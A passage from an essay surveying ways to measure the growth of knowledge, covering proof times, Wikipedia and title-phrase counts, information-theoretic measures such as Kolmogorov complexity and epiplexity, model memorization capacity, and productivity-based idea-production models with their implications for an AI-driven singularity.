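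The average also moves in the wrong direction when someone solves a very old problem. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, after 357 years, and together with two younger conjectures it gives that year an average of 136 years. The only entry for 1990 is a conjecture that Ken Ribet proved after three years, so this measure rates 1990 as a far better year for mathematics than 1994.

In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann had stated it in 1859, 167 years earlier. That is three times the average on the list, and only three of the 61 conjectures took longer to settle. Anyone who extended the series to 2026 would therefore count one of the most celebrated results in mathematics as a sign that progress had slowed. If AI systems then settled the other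 great problems of the nineteenth century, the measured pace would slow further.

The list leaves out conjectures that turned out to be false, although a counterexample is also knowledge. It also leaves out open conjectures, which biases the recent entries toward those proved quickly. A conjecture from 1990 could appear on a list ending in 2021 only if someone had proved it within 31 years. A better test would follow all the conjectures stated in a given decade and measure what share of them mathematicians had settled after 10, 20 and 50 years.

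### Wikipedia articles and categories

Encyclopedia articles differ from papers because editors have to decide that a topic deserves an entry, and a thousand papers on that topic still make one article. Zhang (2022), in *Growth Rates of Knowledge*, tracked the English Wikipedia through monthly snapshots from 2001 to January 2022. Until 2006 it grew roughly as the cube of time, which he attributes to the ease of importing material from existing sources. Since then the number of articles has grown approximately as t/ln t, where t is time. This is slightly slower than linear growth, with the number of articles added each month slowly declining.

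Zhang used this formula to forecast 7.23 million articles for January 2025 and 7.48 million for January 2026. Its estimate for February 2022 was already 0.8% too high, and Wikipedia did not pass seven million articles until May 2025, so growth has slowed more than he expected.

Wikipedia's editors sort articles into categories such as "Linear algebra", which belongs to "Algebra", which belongs to "Mathematics". The number of categories grew as t ln t, slightly faster than linear, and so did the number of research fields that software detected automatically in Microsoft Academic Graph. When Zhang counted only the Wikipedia categories three levels down from about a dozen academic subjects, the growth was linear. He calls ideas, meaning categories and fields, "cheap" compared with articles, and considers papers cheaper still. The number of papers grew almost exponentially over the same period.

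These headings have no fixed size, so an editor can divide one category into five without anybody having learned anything. The system can also contain contradictions. Zhang found that physics and mathematics were each listed as a subcategory of the other. The number of articles is limited by the supply of volunteers to write them, and the number of editors has followed nearly the same curve. The slowdown may reflect a shortage of volunteers or of unwritten topics as much as slower growth in human knowledge.

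### Distinct concepts in titles

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counted the different phrases in the titles of 20 million physics, astronomy and biomedicine articles as a proxy for the number of scientific concepts. "Mass-energy equivalence" counts separately from "mass" and "energy". She shortened phrases of more than three words to their last three words, so high-resolution and low-temperature scanning tunneling microscopy both count as "scanning tunneling microscopy".

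A larger set of titles contains more distinct phrases, so she counted the distinct phrases in samples of equal size, each with 10,000 phrases from about 3,000 articles. Over the periods she studied, the number of papers published per year rose by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. The variety of concepts rose only by a factor of a few, and she describes its growth as linear. The two measures also moved independently. During the Second World War, the output of American physics journals fell to a fifth of its previous level, but the variety of their topics did not shrink. In the 1970s, output stagnated while variety grew at its fastest.

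The fixed sample makes fair comparisons possible, but it also limits the growth curve, because a sample of 10,000 phrases cannot contain more than 10,000 different ones. Suppose that all the concepts in a field are equally common and their number doubles repeatedly, from 5,000 to 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Samples of 10,000 phrases would contain about 4,300, 6,300, 7,900, 8,800 and 9,400 different concepts, so exponential growth would show up as a gentle rise that levels off.

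Milojević tested samples of several sizes and found that the trend did not depend on sample size once samples had at least 10,000 phrases. This makes the timing of faster and slower periods more credible. However, the count is not a cumulative total, because each sample shows how varied a field is at one time and contains no record of earlier concepts. A field that replaced all its concepts every decade could keep the same score forever. Milojević does not equate the count with knowledge.

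She adds that linear growth matches the length of textbooks and graduate courses, which has not grown exponentially. But their length depends on how much a student can learn in a few years, so they would stay short even if knowledge grew exponentially.

A shift towards large teams can also lower a field's score without any loss of earlier knowledge. In physics, articles by teams of more than 100 people covered only 35% as much ground as the same number of articles by individuals or small teams. *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) builds on the method behind this figure with several ways of extracting phrases, but still treats the best proxy for a distinct idea as an open question.

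### The item decides the curve

These studies draw on overlapping bodies of work, mostly from the same decades, and their growth curves differ mainly because they count different things.

| What counts as one item | Growth | What holds the curve in that shape |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | Exponential | The number of researchers, and how finely they divide their results |
| A work that modern papers cite | Faster exponential | Authors stop citing older work |
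| An equal step in the logarithm of information | Linear | Rescher's definition, if information grows exponentially |
| A bit of KQI | Nearly linear | Chains of citations lengthen steadily |
| A Wikipedia article | Slightly slower than linear | Volunteers' time and the supply of topics |
| A Wikipedia category or a research field | Linear or slightly faster | How finely people or software classify |
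| A different phrase in a fixed sample of titles | Roughly linear | The size of the sample |

Counts that give full credit for every repetition and refinement grow exponentially. Growth becomes roughly linear when the measure counts many papers as one item, takes a logarithm, or uses a fixed sample. Kang and colleagues therefore have good reason to reject the paper count as a measure of knowledge, but much weaker reason to conclude that knowledge grows linearly.

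The disagreement has limited importance for forecasting a technological singularity, because neither exponential nor linear growth becomes infinite at any date. Ord showed that a finite-time singularity would still be visible after taking a logarithm, and two centuries of publications show no sign of one. A forecaster who expects one has to assume that something will change, for example that AI systems will take over research. Paper counts would then be a poor way to check the forecast, because the same systems can also multiply papers. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, the count rose by 722 regardless of how much the manuscripts contributed to knowledge.

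## Bits, complexity measures and the counting of facts

Papers, articles and phrases vary in size, which is why the growth curve depended so heavily on the item counted. A bit is always the same size, and engineers can express films, books and phone calls in bits, so Hilbert and López could add them together. If researchers could measure knowledge in bits too, they would have the constant unit that growth models require.

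### Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity

In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, an outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of information. A fair coin toss carries one bit. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, heads carries 0.0145 bits and tails 6.6. The average over all outcomes, called entropy, is the smallest average number of bits a sender needs per outcome.

Shannon's formula uses only the probabilities of the outcomes. Ten tosses of a fair coin carry ten bits whether they come out 1111111111 or 1001011100, although the first has an obvious pattern. An outcome that was certain carries no Shannon information, so the digits of π, which are fixed, carry none, even for someone who has not yet calculated them.

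In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and two other mathematicians independently proposed a measure that applies to single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. To produce the million-digit string 010101…, a program only has to print "01" half a million times. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, since fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves even ten bits.

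The coin tosses therefore score highest, although nobody learns anything about the world from them. An encyclopedia with its letters shuffled at random would also score higher than the original. Goertzel (1992) objects in *Measuring Static Complexity* that a tree, a human being or the sequence of prime numbers is, in an ordinary sense, more complex than a random string.

There is also no general way to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. A compression program gives an upper limit, but a shorter description may always exist. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that any given system of axioms has a limit, and nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity is above it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines, which is less than a page of text. A forecaster could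 track the compressed size of a library instead, but the figure would fall whenever someone wrote better compression software, even if the library stayed the same.

The programming language also affects the result. An object's complexity in one language differs from its complexity in another by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. A constant of a million bits hardly changes the total for a library of a trillion bits, but a discovery that adds a hundred bits in one language may add none in the other.

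### Separating structure from noise

Goertzel discusses two repairs from the 1980s. Charles Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time that an object's shortest program takes to run. Both 010101… and a random string are shallow, because a computer can print them quickly. A table of the moon's positions over the next century is deeper, because it saves its owner a long calculation from the laws of motion and a few starting values. Logical depth is measured in computing steps rather than bits, and it reflects the work already done, whether or not anyone wanted the result.

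Moshe Koppel's measure, called sophistication, is still counted in bits, but it divides an object's description into a rule and the details the rule leaves open. Suppose someone tosses a coin 500 times and writes each result twice, as in 00111100. The rule is that digits come in identical pairs, and the details are the 500 results. Only the length of the rule counts towards sophistication. A random string scores close to zero because its rule is just "any string of this length".

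Neither repair can practically be applied to a large body of knowledge. Calculating logical depth requires the shortest program, which nobody can be sure of having found. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but Chaitin's limit also applies to sophistication, so mathematicians cannot prove that any particular string is highly sophisticated.

Finzi and colleagues get round this by limiting the observer's computing time. Their measure, epiplexity, starts from all the programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time budget T. From these they choose the program P that minimizes

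|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the number of bits still needed to specify the data once the program is known. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity. The second term measures what still looks random to an observer with that budget.

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers train neural networks and estimate how much information the networks absorb. For a rough estimate, they track the loss, a measure of how badly a network predicts the next piece of data, and add up the gap between the loss and its final value over the course of training. Random data score low because the loss never falls, and trivial data score low because it falls almost at once. Data that a network keeps learning from score high.

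They tried this on rows of cells that change according to simple rules. Three rules of almost equal length gave very different results. Rule 15 produced little information, rule 30 produced only apparent randomness, and rule 54 produced a mixture of randomness and learnable structure. They then compared samples of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, and over 99% of the information in the images was random. Text also had higher epiplexity than images and video when they extrapolated to a trillion tokens, the word fragments or other small units that such networks process.

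Estimates of epiplexity therefore exist for large bodies of text, but they compare different kinds of data, not one literature at successive dates. Finzi and colleagues derive how epiplexity depends on the size of a dataset. With unlimited computing, it grows as D^(1−β), where D is the number of tokens and β describes how fast additional training data improve the network. If β is 0.3, for example, doubling the text raises epiplexity by 62%. If the amount of text grew exponentially, the structure it contains would too, whereas Rescher's logarithmic law gives linear growth. But the formula assumes that new text resembles the old, so it cannot show whether a particular century added unusually many ideas.

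A larger time budget usually reveals more structure, so a forecaster who used each year's best computers would record growth in a library that never changed. Fixing the budget would solve this, much as Hilbert and López kept to the compression software of 2007, but there is no natural budget to choose. A larger budget can also lower measured epiplexity. In one experiment with rule 54, networks with small budgets learned a growing collection of shortcuts. Above a certain budget, simulating the rule step by step became the better method, and measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

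Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Chess records that gave the final position before the moves had higher epiplexity than records of the same games in the usual order. Networks trained on the reversed records were also better at judging which side was ahead, which is evidence that the measure captures something useful. Still, rearranging a stock of knowledge should not make it grow. Epiplexity depends, too, on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code.

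### What a proof adds

Mathematics is a hard test for measures based on bits, because every theorem follows from the axioms. Given the statement of a provable theorem, a short program can check all possible proofs in order of length until it finds one that works. The Kolmogorov complexity of that proof is therefore at most the length of the statement plus the length of the program, however long the proof is. Proving a conjecture adds almost no algorithmic information to the axioms and the conjecture.

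Shannon's measure gives a similarly odd result. A mathematician who is already 99% sure of a conjecture gains only 0.0145 bits from learning that it is true, about a seventieth of the information from a fair coin toss.

Neither measure counts the work of finding the proof, though the exhaustive search would take far longer than anyone could wait. Finzi and colleagues cite mathematics as one reason to limit the observer's time. Another is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone. The rules and the learning method have short descriptions, yet the trained network holds megabytes of information about how to play well.

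Proof length is no better as a measure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version posted on November 25 had only 76,000 lines, and the computer checks in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed both. A line count would show a loss of more than 99%, although mathematicians knew no less than before. A shorter proof may even teach them more, because they are more likely to understand it. Line counts also depend on how much of the mathematics a proof can import from existing libraries.

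### Counting truths

Counting theorems instead of lines would give the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as 2 + 2 = 4. It would also require a rule for what counts as one truth. Anyone who knows that Paris is in France can infer that "Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese" is true, and any other sentence could replace the second half. Joining known truths with "and" also produces endless new ones. If all of these count, everyone who knows anything knows infinitely many things. Excluding whatever follows from something already known would remove these trivial truths, but also the theorems of mathematics.

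Sentences do not supply a unit either. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, considers the statement that one grain of sand is a certain distance from another. This can be counted as one truth, or as three if we separately count that x is a grain of sand, that y is a grain of sand, and that they are that far apart. Adding that x exists and that y exists makes five. Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* compares the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a tourist pamphlet of 37 sentences about a Scottish castle. If the whole encyclopedia were printed as one enormous sentence, the pamphlet would contain 37 times as many sentences but not 37 times as much truth.

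Some early twentieth-century philosophers, including Bertrand Russell, hoped to analyse every statement into simple "atomic" facts. Treanor finds no good reason to believe that ordinary statements break down this way. For instance, the pamphlet says that the castle is made of sandstone without containing the full truth about what sandstone is.

Even if atomic facts exist, their number might not measure knowledge. In *The Measure of Knowledge*, Treanor (2013) imagines two gifted people. Smith travels the world and learns everything in a 30-volume encyclopedia. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, repeatedly pulling out a tape measure and memorizing the reading. Jones learns at least as many atomic facts as Smith, yet Smith clearly knows more. If the readings are random enough, a list of them could also have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than the encyclopedia.

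Counting the truths a person doesn't know fails too, because if there are infinitely many truths, a person who learns a million is still ignorant of infinitely many. Treanor cites an argument by the philosopher David Vander Laan that extends the problem to differences between possible worlds. Suppose two worlds differ in whether a certain shirt has an even number of threads. Then they also differ in whether the sentence "if Paris is in France, the shirt has an even number of threads" is true. Any other truth the worlds share can replace the one about Paris. Two worlds that differ at all therefore differ on infinitely many propositions, so the number of differences cannot show which worlds are close to each other.

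Treanor proposes measuring knowledge by similarity instead of by counting. On this view, people know more when the picture their knowledge gives of the world is more like the world itself. Smith's picture resembles the world far better than Jones's does. Large facts can then contribute much more than small ones, and knowledge doesn't have to be divided into pieces.

The proposal explains knowing more in terms of being more similar, which is also a difficult comparison. Treanor admits that philosophers do not understand similarity well, and that his account needs an answer to famous arguments against objective overall similarity. Habgood-Coote, in *Knowing More (About Questions)*, adds that the proposal is not strictly a system of measurement, because it only reduces one comparison to the other. A growth model needs numbers, but Treanor asks only for a ranking. Even a perfect ranking would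 give an ordinal scale, from which growth rates cannot be calculated.

Habgood-Coote returns to counting, but counts the answers to a particular question. The question of which of two guests came to a party has four complete answers: both, neither, only the first, or only the second. Knowing that the first guest came rules out two of them. Knowing only that the second came if the first did rules out one. Disjunctions such as "the first guest came or the moon is made of cheese" don't add to the count, because they are not complete answers to the question.

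His count has a natural zero, complete ignorance, so he is tempted to call it a ratio scale. He hesitates because ruling out one more answer may not always add the same amount of knowledge. How the gains are measured affects the growth curve. With ten possible guests, there are 1,024 complete answers to the question of who came. Learning whether the first guest came rules out 512 of them, the second 256, and the tenth only one. Learning therefore slows sharply when measured by the number of answers ruled out, but is steady when measured by the logarithm of the answers still open, because each guest then contributes exactly one bit.

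A forecaster would also have to add up knowledge about different questions, but Habgood-Coote offers no general way to do so. He thinks it more natural to ask who knows more about plumbing than who knows more overall. Mathematics is again a problem, because his method distinguishes answers by the possible worlds in which they are true. Mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so the method cannot tell them apart.

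### Bits in human and artificial memory

Psychologists and computer scientists have avoided these problems by measuring how much information a memory can hold. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on memory for words, pictures and other material to estimate that people retain roughly two bits a second while learning. He also estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds on the order of a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. He inferred these figures from performance on memory tests, so they do not depend on how the brain stores information. However, they do not measure what people can do with what they remember.

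Language models allow more controlled experiments, because researchers can choose everything a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each included a person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits to store, and the full set of attributes takes about 47. The place of work adds almost nothing because it follows from the employer. Models stored about two bits per parameter (a number adjusted during training) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

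At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this exceeds the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that those sources contain about 20.5 billion words, so their claim is true only if the sources hold an average of less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. They measured the capacity of models but not the amount of knowledge in the sources, and they acknowledge that it is hard to define one piece of human knowledge.

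Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings in *How much do language models memorize?* and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar method to random labels and gets about 0.8 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that earlier experiments, including those of Morris and colleagues, used too little tuning and training for models to reach full capacity on larger datasets.

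Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so the bits a model stores from them can be counted exactly but are useless for any other purpose. With real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. As the amount of text increased further, the models memorized less of it and relied more on general patterns. The number of memorized bits can therefore fall while a model becomes more capable. For example, a model that has learned to multiply can work out 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored the answer.

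Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found the same divide in models released over several years. He wrote 1,400 questions about facts that can't be deduced, such as the year in which an obscure institution was founded. Storing such a year takes about nine bits, even if it is known to lie between 1500 and 2025. Scores rose with the logarithm of a model's size, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, developers have fitted skills such as reasoning and following instructions into smaller models, and Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter on ordinary benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months. Research depends heavily on such skills, so a count of stored facts would miss much of the knowledge that speeds up further growth.

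## Productivity as a measure of the stock of ideas

Economists usually avoid counting facts or bits and infer the amount of knowledge from its effect on production. If an economy produces more than before with the same machines and the same hours of work, people have presumably found better ways of using them. The standard formula is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third. Statisticians publish figures for everything except A, so economists calculate A as whatever the rest leaves unexplained, and call it total factor productivity. If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for two-thirds of a point. The remaining 1.3 points are productivity growth.

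Growth theorists treat A as the stock of ideas. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, describes it as an index of technology, such as the stock of knowledge or the number of ideas. NYU's Stern business school goes further in a summary of one professor's research, writing that productivity "can also be referred to as knowledge".

Productivity is linked to the stock of ideas because any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhoea. Each child needs a separate dose, but nobody has to rediscover the recipe. Similarly, a company can double its output by building a second factory from the old plans. If it also improves the plans, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which people do not have to divide among themselves.

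### Romer's equation and Jones's revision

The economist Paul Romer built a model on this insight in 1990 and later shared a Nobel prize for it with Nordhaus. In his model A is the number of designs for capital goods, and it grows according to

dA/dt = δHA

where H is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is its productivity. The feedback exponent is exactly 1, so a fixed research workforce produces a constant percentage growth rate, and twice the workforce produces twice the rate.

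Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that this prediction conflicts with the record of the industrialized economies, where research effort had risen greatly and growth had not. His revised equation is the one that Ord traces in models of AI research. For percentage growth it is

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

where I is research effort and θ is a constant. If β is 1, the same effort yields half the percentage growth once technology has doubled, because ideas have become harder to find. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 41% more, because some duplicate one another's work. Romer's equation is the special case with β = 0 and λ = 1.

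When β is above zero, a fixed research effort produces ever slower productivity growth. If research effort grows at a steady rate, productivity growth settles at λ/β times that rate. For example, if λ/β is a quarter, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains productivity growth of 1% a year.

Whether A can become infinite at a finite date depends on how research effort changes as A grows. If effort is fixed, this singularity occurs only when β is negative, meaning that each idea makes further percentage gains easier. If effort rises in proportion to A, the rate of change of A is proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. A singularity then occurs when λ is larger than β, because the exponent is greater than 1.

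The condition is weaker still if an economy can build its own researchers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that AI could restore the loop between output and ideas that falling birth rates broke around 1880. Suppose that AI systems do all the work people now do. They count as capital, so output is simply Y = AK. If the economy invests a fixed share s of output, then dK/dt = sAK. If it also puts a fixed share of its capital into research, A ends up growing as K^(λ/(1+β)), and the feedback exponent for capital is

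1 + λ/(1+β)

This is above 1 for every positive λ, no matter how steeply ideas become harder to find. Davidson considers explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, plausible by 2100 but far from certain. One of his reservations is that a few tasks machines cannot do might hold back the rest.

### Research productivity and the unit of an idea

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which is estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In its best-known case, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

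"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports falling research productivity in medicine and in work on crop yields. Across the whole United States economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

These results depend on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. On that definition, chip designers have had the same number of ideas every year since 1971, because each idea multiplies the number of transistors by a fixed factor. Moravec made the same assumption when he set computer speed equal to e^X. In Romer's model, constant percentage growth means that the number of new designs per year grows exponentially. The same growth curve therefore implies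 a stock of ideas that grows linearly under Bloom's definition and exponentially under Romer's.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how much the choice matters. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the yearly gain in transistors was about 1.16 million times larger at the end of that period. They also found that Bloom and colleagues had switched units between cases. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved because life expectancy had risen in a straight line, but they used percentages for crop yields, which had also risen in a straight line.

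In a reply published with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit and restated their claim as one about exponential growth. They argued that if a field makes only linear progress while its research effort rises sharply, exponential growth has become even harder to achieve there. This is a good answer for forecasting output, because the research needed to double transistor density is the same whatever people count as an idea.

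Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on the unit used to measure them. With λ = 1, Jones's equation implies that each year of a researcher's work raises A^β by the same amount, where A is productivity. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3.1 for the American economy. Someone who measured ideas by productivity to the power 3.1 would therefore conclude that they are exactly as easy to find as they were in the 1930s, but would make the same forecasts of output as someone who measured them by productivity itself.

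### Two per cent or two points

Most growth models assume that productivity grows by a constant percentage. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that it grows by a constant amount. The table shows how an index that starts at 100 grows under each rule.

| Years | Growth of 2% a year | Gain of 2 points a year | Percentage growth rate under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.0% |
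| 10 | 122 | 120 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 269 | 200 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 724 | 300 | 0.7% |

Productivity that grows by a constant percentage is less than 2% higher after ten years than productivity that grows by a constant amount, but more than twice as high after a century. Philippon fitted both rules to American data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict productivity up to 2019. The constant-amount rule was much more accurate. In a second test, he updated each forecast as new data arrived. The typical error over 20 years was 6.9% of average productivity for constant amounts and 11.2% for constant percentages. He also simulated economies with truly exponential growth to see how often the constant-amount rule would be more accurate by chance. At a horizon of ten years, its advantage was as large as in the real data in only about 2% of the simulations.

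He then examined 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, and the straight line did better in every one. He argues that the productivity slowdown economists have puzzled over since the 1970s appears because a constant yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising total.

A contributor to the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* cites a contrary re-analysis, in which exponentials fit better than a straight line over longer periods. According to the re-analysis, the straight line's recent success comes more from assumptions about random errors than from the growth rule.

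Philippon finds that productivity in modern history has grown along a series of straight lines, with breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He connects the breaks with technologies that changed the whole economy, such as electricity. With productivity in 1930 set to 100, it rose by about 0.1 points a year from 1650, by 0.46 from 1830 and by 4.2 after 1930. For the period before 1930, he estimated productivity from British income per person, using what he calls "heroic assumptions".

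A series of ever steeper lines can approximate an accelerating curve, as it could with the citation index of Kang and colleagues. Philippon's summary model allows acceleration. Each year has at most about a 1% chance of a new break, which resets the yearly gain in proportion to the level that productivity has reached. Productivity growth just after the three breaks was 0.35%, 0.94% and 4.4% a year. A straight line since 1930 is therefore good evidence against a singularity that builds up smoothly from present trends, but weak evidence about what a fourth break would bring.

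The straight line also depends on how economists write their formula. Some multiply only labour by technology, writing Y = K^α (ML)^(1−α), where M is technology. The two versions describe the same economy, but M equals A^(1/(1−α)), which is A^1.5 when α is a third. If A goes from 100 to 200 to 300, M goes from 100 to 283 to 520, so its gains grow larger. The feedback exponent is 0 for A and one-third for M. Philippon mentions this briefly. The choice of formula doesn't change his forecasts of output, but the claim that "ideas add up and do not multiply" depends partly on it.

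### Productivity can fall while technology advances

Guzey and colleagues think that nobody should use total factor productivity (TFP) to measure innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. If TFP measured the stock of ideas, this decline would mean that Italians had lost technological knowledge over those five decades.

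A contains everything the formula leaves out. The agency that compiles the American figures warns that they reflect energy use, managerial skill and the level of output, among other influences. Recessions lower A because factories stand idle. Laws or monopolies that keep capital and workers in the wrong firms also lower it.

The reply by Bloom and colleagues does not address this objection. Despite recessions, the productivity trend over several decades still reflects technology fairly well in the United States, where the decline lasted a decade, but not in Italy. The long-run trend also does not help a forecaster who wants to know whether growth is speeding up now, because a recession or a recovery can move productivity by more in a few years than any plausible change in the flow of ideas.

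### The price of light

Even in calm years, measured productivity depends on prices. Statisticians divide total spending by a price index to remove inflation. When a product improves, they must decide how much of its price reflects the improvement. If they miss an improvement, they record too little output, and productivity growth comes out too low by the same amount.

In a history of lighting published in the 1990s, Nordhaus showed how large this error can be. Conventional indexes track the prices of things people buy to get light, such as candles, lamps, gas and electricity, but he calculated the price of the light itself. He estimated that the conventional method had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of about a thousand since 1800, or about 3.5% a year. Most of the progress had come from switching to new devices, and an index that starts tracking a device only once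 it is on sale misses the gain from the switch.

A household that replaces an old 100-watt bulb with a 15-watt LED lamp gets the same light and spends 85% less on electricity for lighting. Since the price of electricity hasn't changed, the statistics show that the household consumes 85% less. Measured in light, its consumption is the same and the running cost has fallen by 85%.

Free products are a more extreme case. Guzey and colleagues quote a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who compare Wikipedia with the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia has over 60 times as many articles and far more readers. But sales of the *Britannica* counted towards national output, and Wikipedia has almost no revenue, so the switch to Wikipedia reduced measured output.

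A constant error of this kind would lower the measured growth rate without hiding an acceleration, but a growing error would change the shape of the curve. In the table above, a gain of 2 points a year means growth of 2% at the start and 1% after 50 years. If statisticians captured all improvements in quality at first but missed 1 percentage point of annual growth by the end, with the error rising in step with the apparent slowdown, true growth would have been a steady 2%, and the error would have made an exponential look like Philippon's straight line. No price index is accurate enough to rule out a drift of 1 percentage point over 50 years.

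### Estimating the exponents

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) review the methods for estimating β and λ. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of productivity by that of research effort, which gives the ratio λ/β. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, for a ratio of 0.27. This method assumes that both have grown steadily for a long time, and it cannot estimate the two exponents separately.

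To estimate the two exponents separately, Erdil and colleagues added random shocks to Jones's equation and fitted it to the same data, which they took from Bloom and colleagues. Their best estimates were 5.4 for β and 1.3 for λ, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. The estimates were imprecise because productivity and research effort rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data held about as much information for telling the exponents apart as three independent observations.

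They could not even rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity. They do not believe this, but they conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers caused American growth must have reasons from outside these data. This uncertainty matters for forecasts of a singularity. In the economy where AI systems do all the work, there is no singularity if λ is zero. Even a large disagreement about β hardly matters there, since the feedback exponent for capital is 1.24 with the values of Bloom and colleagues and 1.21 with those of Erdil and colleagues.

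Other data give very different exponents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the exponent on existing ideas in the production of new ones, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. The estimates range from 0.02 to 1.44, and the highest is from a study by Yasser Abdih and Frederick Joutz.

| Source | Power of A in dA/dt | Growth of A if research effort stays fixed |
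|---|---|---|
| Abdih and Joutz | 1.44 | Infinite at a finite date |
| Romer | 1, by assumption | Exponential |
| Philippon | 0 | Linear |
| Bloom and colleagues | −2.1 | Slower than linear |
| Erdil and colleagues | −4.4 | Slower still |

Philippon gets a power of zero from the path of productivity alone. Research effort rose nearly thirtyfold between 1948 and 2014. If the yearly gain in productivity stayed the same over that period, the power in Jones's equation with λ = 1 must be about −3.6. Philippon accepts that his model does not explain why so many more researchers did not produce larger gains.

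The exponents in the table differ partly because they are based on different measures of A. But productivity estimates can differ even when the definition is the same. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates for China from 1978 onwards. One uses official output figures and shows productivity growing by 3.6% a year until 2004, which multiplies it by 2.5. The other uses a higher figure for output in 1978 and shows growth close to zero.

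### Where the boundary goes

Defining ideas by their effect on output avoids several problems that made the counts of papers and truths fail. Nobody has to decide whether OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contain 722 ideas or 372, or whether a long sentence holds more truth than a short one. Repeating an idea doesn't increase the measured stock, and prices give the effects of a vaccine and a sorting algorithm a common unit. Productivity also has a true zero, so its percentage growth is meaningful.

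The boundary problem also affects the definition of output. National accounts include the *Britannica* but leave out most of the value of Wikipedia. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing to them unless someone sold a product that depended on it. Economists must also choose which inputs to subtract. If they count education as an input, part of what people know moves from A into labour, even though the nation's schools have not changed.

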